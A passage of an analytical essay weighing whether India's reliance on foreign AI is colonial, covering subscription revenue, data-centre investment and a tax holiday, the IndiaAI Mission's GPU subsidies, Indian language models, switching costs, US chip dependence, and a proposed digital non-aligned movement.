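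Where the money goes supports part of this. The user gets an answer but no payment for the data. Jio and Airtel earn their usual fees for mobile service, and the free AI helps them keep customers. Of a ₹399 subscription, about ₹61 is Indian sales tax and the other ₹338 goes to OpenAI, less any app store commission. OpenAI spends much of its revenue on computing, which benefits cloud companies and Nvidia. Indians can earn money from the earlier steps, but few do. Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, paid villagers about $5 an hour in 2023 to record speech in their own languages, with a further payment if it resold the recordings.

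So most of the profit is made outside India, but data may not be the main reason. A company that already has hundreds of millions of chats learns little from one more, whereas each extra user can buy a subscription or see an advertisement. India's strongest bargaining advantage is its market, which a company cannot copy and take abroad. Hao's objection applies better to rare data, such as recordings in a language with few speakers, than to everyday chats in Hindi or English.

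India could also make AI companies pay for the work they train on. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they had obtained lawfully, but requiring them to pay royalties to a central body that would distribute the money. Authors would lose the right to refuse, but even a little-known writer in Tamil might receive royalties, unlike the foreign authors who were left out of the American settlement over pirated books.

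### Data centres and a tax holiday until 2047

India also wants the computers located within its borders. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have together committed $80.5 billion, according to ANI's *India Rises as Global Data Centre Hub Amid US, Europe Capacity Crunch* (2026). IANS's *Global Firms Invest Billions in India's Economy* (2026) puts Google's share at $15 billion and Amazon's at $48 billion by 2030, and adds $30 billion from AirTrunk, a data centre company. Indian conglomerates are building too, and Prokerala's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026) reports that the Adani Group plans to spend $100 billion by 2035.

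Much of this has only been promised so far. In February the Press Information Bureau counted $70 billion of projects under way and another $90 billion announced. In October the bank Nomura warned that shortages of power and water could hold projects back, according to Business Standard's *India's data centre boom lifts IT investments, but challenges persist* (2026).

Nomura credits part of the boom to a tax holiday in the 2026 budget. A foreign company that sells cloud computing to the world from Indian data centres will owe no Indian tax on that income until 2047, the centenary of independence. It must rent the data centre from an Indian company, which can be its own subsidiary, and sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Both Indian companies pay tax as usual. A subsidiary can satisfy the tax authorities by declaring a profit of 15 percent on its costs.

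Suppose such a subsidiary spends $100 million a year running a data centre, and its parent sells the computing abroad for $200 million. Leaving other costs aside, the group makes $100 million in profit. India taxes $15 million of that profit at about 25 percent, collecting just under $4 million.

The government can answer that a 25 percent tax would have raised nothing if the company had built in Malaysia instead, as it could have. That is a fair defence of some incentive, but it does not show that India needed to offer such a large one for so long. An Indian company selling the same service abroad would owe Indian tax on its whole profit. The tax of 1896 removed Indian mills' advantage over British ones, and the tax holiday likewise favours foreign companies over Indian ones, although the foreign companies may still pay tax in their home countries. The major difference is that India's own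 elected parliament passed the tax holiday, and a later parliament can change it.

Investors' own governments can also change the terms. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and admitted that he had not told his own officials. In *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026), Outlook India asked whether this could hit India's $160 billion of planned investment. Britain likewise wanted to export its textiles but not the means of making them, and it banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843.

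### The government's alternative

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the main global AI summits held in a developing country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's principles for AI included access for everyone and national sovereignty over data. The government sees fast adoption and independence as compatible. It thinks Indians should use the best foreign tools now while the state helps Indian companies build their own. The goal of independence is often called sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a country owns or controls.

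The main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. The government subsidises computing time for startups and researchers instead of buying chips itself. Companies bid to supply that time on GPUs, the chips most often used for AI. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, counts more than 38,000 GPUs in the scheme and says users pay about ₹65 an hour, roughly 70 US cents. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the suppliers' lowest bids averaged about ₹115 an hour, and around ₹140 for Nvidia's H100.

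Demand has been weaker than the government hoped. By July it had approved 9.318 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Spread over all the chips, that is:

$$\frac{9{,}318{,}000}{38{,}000} \approx 245 \text{ hours, or about ten days}$$

The official count seems to leave out the largest users. The government gave Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Even added together, the official count and Sarvam's allocation would keep all the chips busy for less than a month. An official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government plans to let suppliers sell unused time to foreign customers. It is nevertheless adding 10,000 GPUs and will buy five years of time on them in advance.

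A shortage of chips is therefore not the only thing holding India back. The first round of bidding included 12,896 H100s. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the number that Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, in:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{12{,}896 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds, or about 224 days}$$

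In practice they couldn't, because the chips belong to different companies, and training one large model requires a fast connection between all the chips. A developer also needs researchers who know which experiments to try, and computing time to run many of them before the final training run.

Sahdev thinks the Mission is wrong to spend more than 40 percent of its budget on computing, because chips lose their value quickly and competition is making computing cheaper anyway. Sahdev sees languages as India's real advantage and wants the state to pay for data that no company will collect. This argument is persuasive given how many chips are idle, and it also answers Hao. Hao and Sahdev both start from the value of a country's data, but Sahdev wants India to develop the data at home.

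The Mission is supporting 20 models by 12 startups. Sarvam has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, Gnani works on speech, and BharatGen is a publicly funded project for Indian languages. *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) notes that three Indian models made headlines at the summit. In Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), an official said that some Indian models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of the leading ones, a figure that can't be checked without a named test.

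A model launched in November is a clearer example of what local work can add. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes how its developers gave 12 Indian scripts a shared alphabet. Most systems split Indian scripts into many small tokens, and companies usually charge by the token, so Hindi costs more to process than English. The shared alphabet reduced 1,012 characters to 350 letters, and OpenAI's method needed up to 2.5 times as many tokens for Indian text. At the same price per token, the new method would cut the cost by up to 60 percent. The developers released it openly, so foreign companies can use it too.

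The practical results are harder to judge because ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists 62 prototypes and 20 deployed products, but not how many people use them. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government is expected to exercise an option to take 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam in return for cheap computing. Taxpayers would then own a stake worth $15 million to $30 million, whereas nobody in Nairobi got anything similar from OpenAI.

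The government's preferred template for AI is its digital public infrastructure, shared systems that any company can build on. The best known is UPI, a payment network that handles more than 20 billion transfers a month. Google Pay and Walmart-controlled PhonePe carry around 80 percent of them, so UPI did not keep foreign companies out. But an Indian body sets the rules, and customers can change apps without changing banks. A public system for AI might work the same way, with foreign and Indian models competing on terms that India sets.

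### Changing supplier

Defenders of India's approach argue against the colonial comparison that Indians today can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini, whereas Indians in 1900 could not exchange British rule for another government.

Threatening to leave for a competitor works well for individual users. Kanchwala reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some people who tried to cancel, complained about the price and named Gemini as their alternative were offered three months at ₹99 a month, a 75 percent discount.

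Countries can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best are Chinese, and in December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that they were about three months behind the leading closed models. A three-month delay would hardly matter to a school or a tax office. A downloaded model also doesn't have to send data to China. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, but in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers.

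Running such a model still takes hardware. Kimi K2, a 2025 version, had a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte of memory, which requires 13 Nvidia H100 chips. In practice, an operator would use two servers with eight chips each, which cost about ₹1,040 ($11) an hour at the subsidised price. A ministry could easily afford that, but it would depend on Nvidia for chips instead of OpenAI for a model.

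It is much harder to replace chips or cloud services than to replace a model. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What India uses | Time needed to switch | If the supplier cuts India off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Days or weeks of testing | Service stops at once |
| Open-weight model | Days or weeks of testing | Existing copies keep working |
| Cloud service | Months, sometimes years | Service stops at once |
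| Chips | Months, to rewrite software | Installed chips keep working, but expansion slows or stops |

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. India had not sanctioned the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An Indian company had lost its email because of a decision by governments that Indians do not elect, though it could challenge the suspension in an Indian court.

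The IndiaAI Mission uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. These suppliers compete on price, but all five are American, so the US government can restrict them all. In January 2025 it announced limits that would have allowed India about 50,000 of the most advanced chips over three years, with exceptions for some companies and small orders. It has since dropped those limits but could impose new ones. India wants its own GPUs within two years, according to Tom's Hardware (*India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*). Even if India designs them, it would probably need a foreign factory to make the most advanced ones.

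American policy is currently to sell AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, with government help to finance them, partly to keep other countries from relying on Chinese technology. This competition gives India some leverage, since each side loses influence if India buys from the other. But buying a package makes it harder to replace parts one at a time, which is how a country would normally reduce its dependence.

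So the argument from competition holds for chatbots and mostly for models, but only partly for clouds and chips. Even for clouds and chips, dependence differs from colonial rule, because the United States could slow India's AI industry but could not tax Indians or force them to work. Germany and Japan also depend on American AI chips, and they are not usually called colonies.

### A digital non-aligned movement

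In his essay for The Ideas Letter, Slobodian suggests a digital non-aligned movement to help countries avoid both complete refusal and complete domination. It would revive an idea from the 1970s and 1980s, when governments in the global South demanded a New International Information Order to loosen rich countries' control of cables and news agencies. He cites Brazil's recent efforts to keep data and build data centres at home as a present-day example.

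India helped to found the original non-aligned movement, and its experience shows that non-alignment works when several countries can supply what a buyer wants. In the 1950s the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped India to build a steel plant. When American politicians balked at financing another, India could still bargain because it had other possible suppliers, and the Soviet Union built that plant as well. India is in a similar position today with AI models but not with the best chips, and at the February summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on chips and minerals. A common front would work better for things that buyers control, such as shared data standards, joint purchases and conditions for entering their markets.

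Slobodian gives two reasons why critics of the technology industry seldom call for national control. One is censorship. China kept out Silicon Valley and built strong companies of its own, but it also suppressed political opposition. India ordered 84 internet shutdowns in 2024, more than any other democracy, according to the campaign group Access Now. In February 2024, a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law after Gemini told a user that some experts had called Modi's policies fascist. A week later the government told companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable AI models. It dropped the demand within about two weeks, after an outcry from startups.

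Critics also worry that local elites would replace foreign ones. In 2019 Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance and India's richest man, called for a movement against "data colonisation" by global corporations. His phone company, Jio, now distributes Google's Gemini and supplies some of India's subsidised GPUs, so it makes money whether India chooses foreign AI or Indian computing. Jio's position looks much like that of the local intermediaries empires relied on, though Jio is large enough to bargain with Google as few village heads could with the Dutch.

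Both objections are serious, but they are stronger against some kinds of national control than others. Public computing that any citizen can use, with open-weight models that the state cannot alter once people have copied them, gives officials little power over what people read, while a ban on foreign models would give them a lot. The government may ask departments in sensitive fields such as defence to avoid foreign models altogether, which is reasonable for military secrets. Applying the same rule to newspapers or universities would leave Indians with fewer ways to get answers their government dislikes.

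### The five tests

Indians can refuse these products, and companies seem to know it, since they offer discounts to people who try to leave. Refusing will become harder if employers or public offices start to require a particular chatbot. The government can also refuse, though it could not quickly do without American chips.

The companies collect personal data by default and without paying for it, which falls short of proper consent, even if users get a useful service in exchange. This is much milder than taxing Bengalis and using the revenue to buy their goods for export.

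Most of the profit from subscriptions and cloud exports will go abroad, and India has chosen not to tax much of it. Indian users, phone companies and builders also gain. A stake in Sarvam would be a small start on sharing the profits with the public.

India is likely to keep engineers, data centres, language tools and a stock of public chips. Whether these grow into an industry depends partly on domestic research, and Nomura partly blames low spending on it for India's rising imports of intellectual property. Java's sugar factories attracted other businesses because they sold to local people. A data centre that exports all its output may attract very few other businesses.

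Indians have courts and votes, but the rules for AI are still new. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in November 2024 for training on its articles, and OpenAI argued that Indian courts had no jurisdiction because its servers were outside India. OpenAI has agreed to use an Indian data centre run by Tata Consultancy Services, and that argument will be harder to make once it does. India passed a data protection law in 2023, but the rules it issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to comply with most of the law.

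India's use of foreign AI is not colonial, and it is hardly extractive while so many people get a service they value for little or nothing. The terms could get worse once the free offers end and businesses have built their work around one supplier. India's best protection is to make switching easy before then, by keeping public data in formats that any model can use and refusing long contracts with a single cloud company. It has less protection against a US decision to block chip sales, which Indian voters could not reverse.
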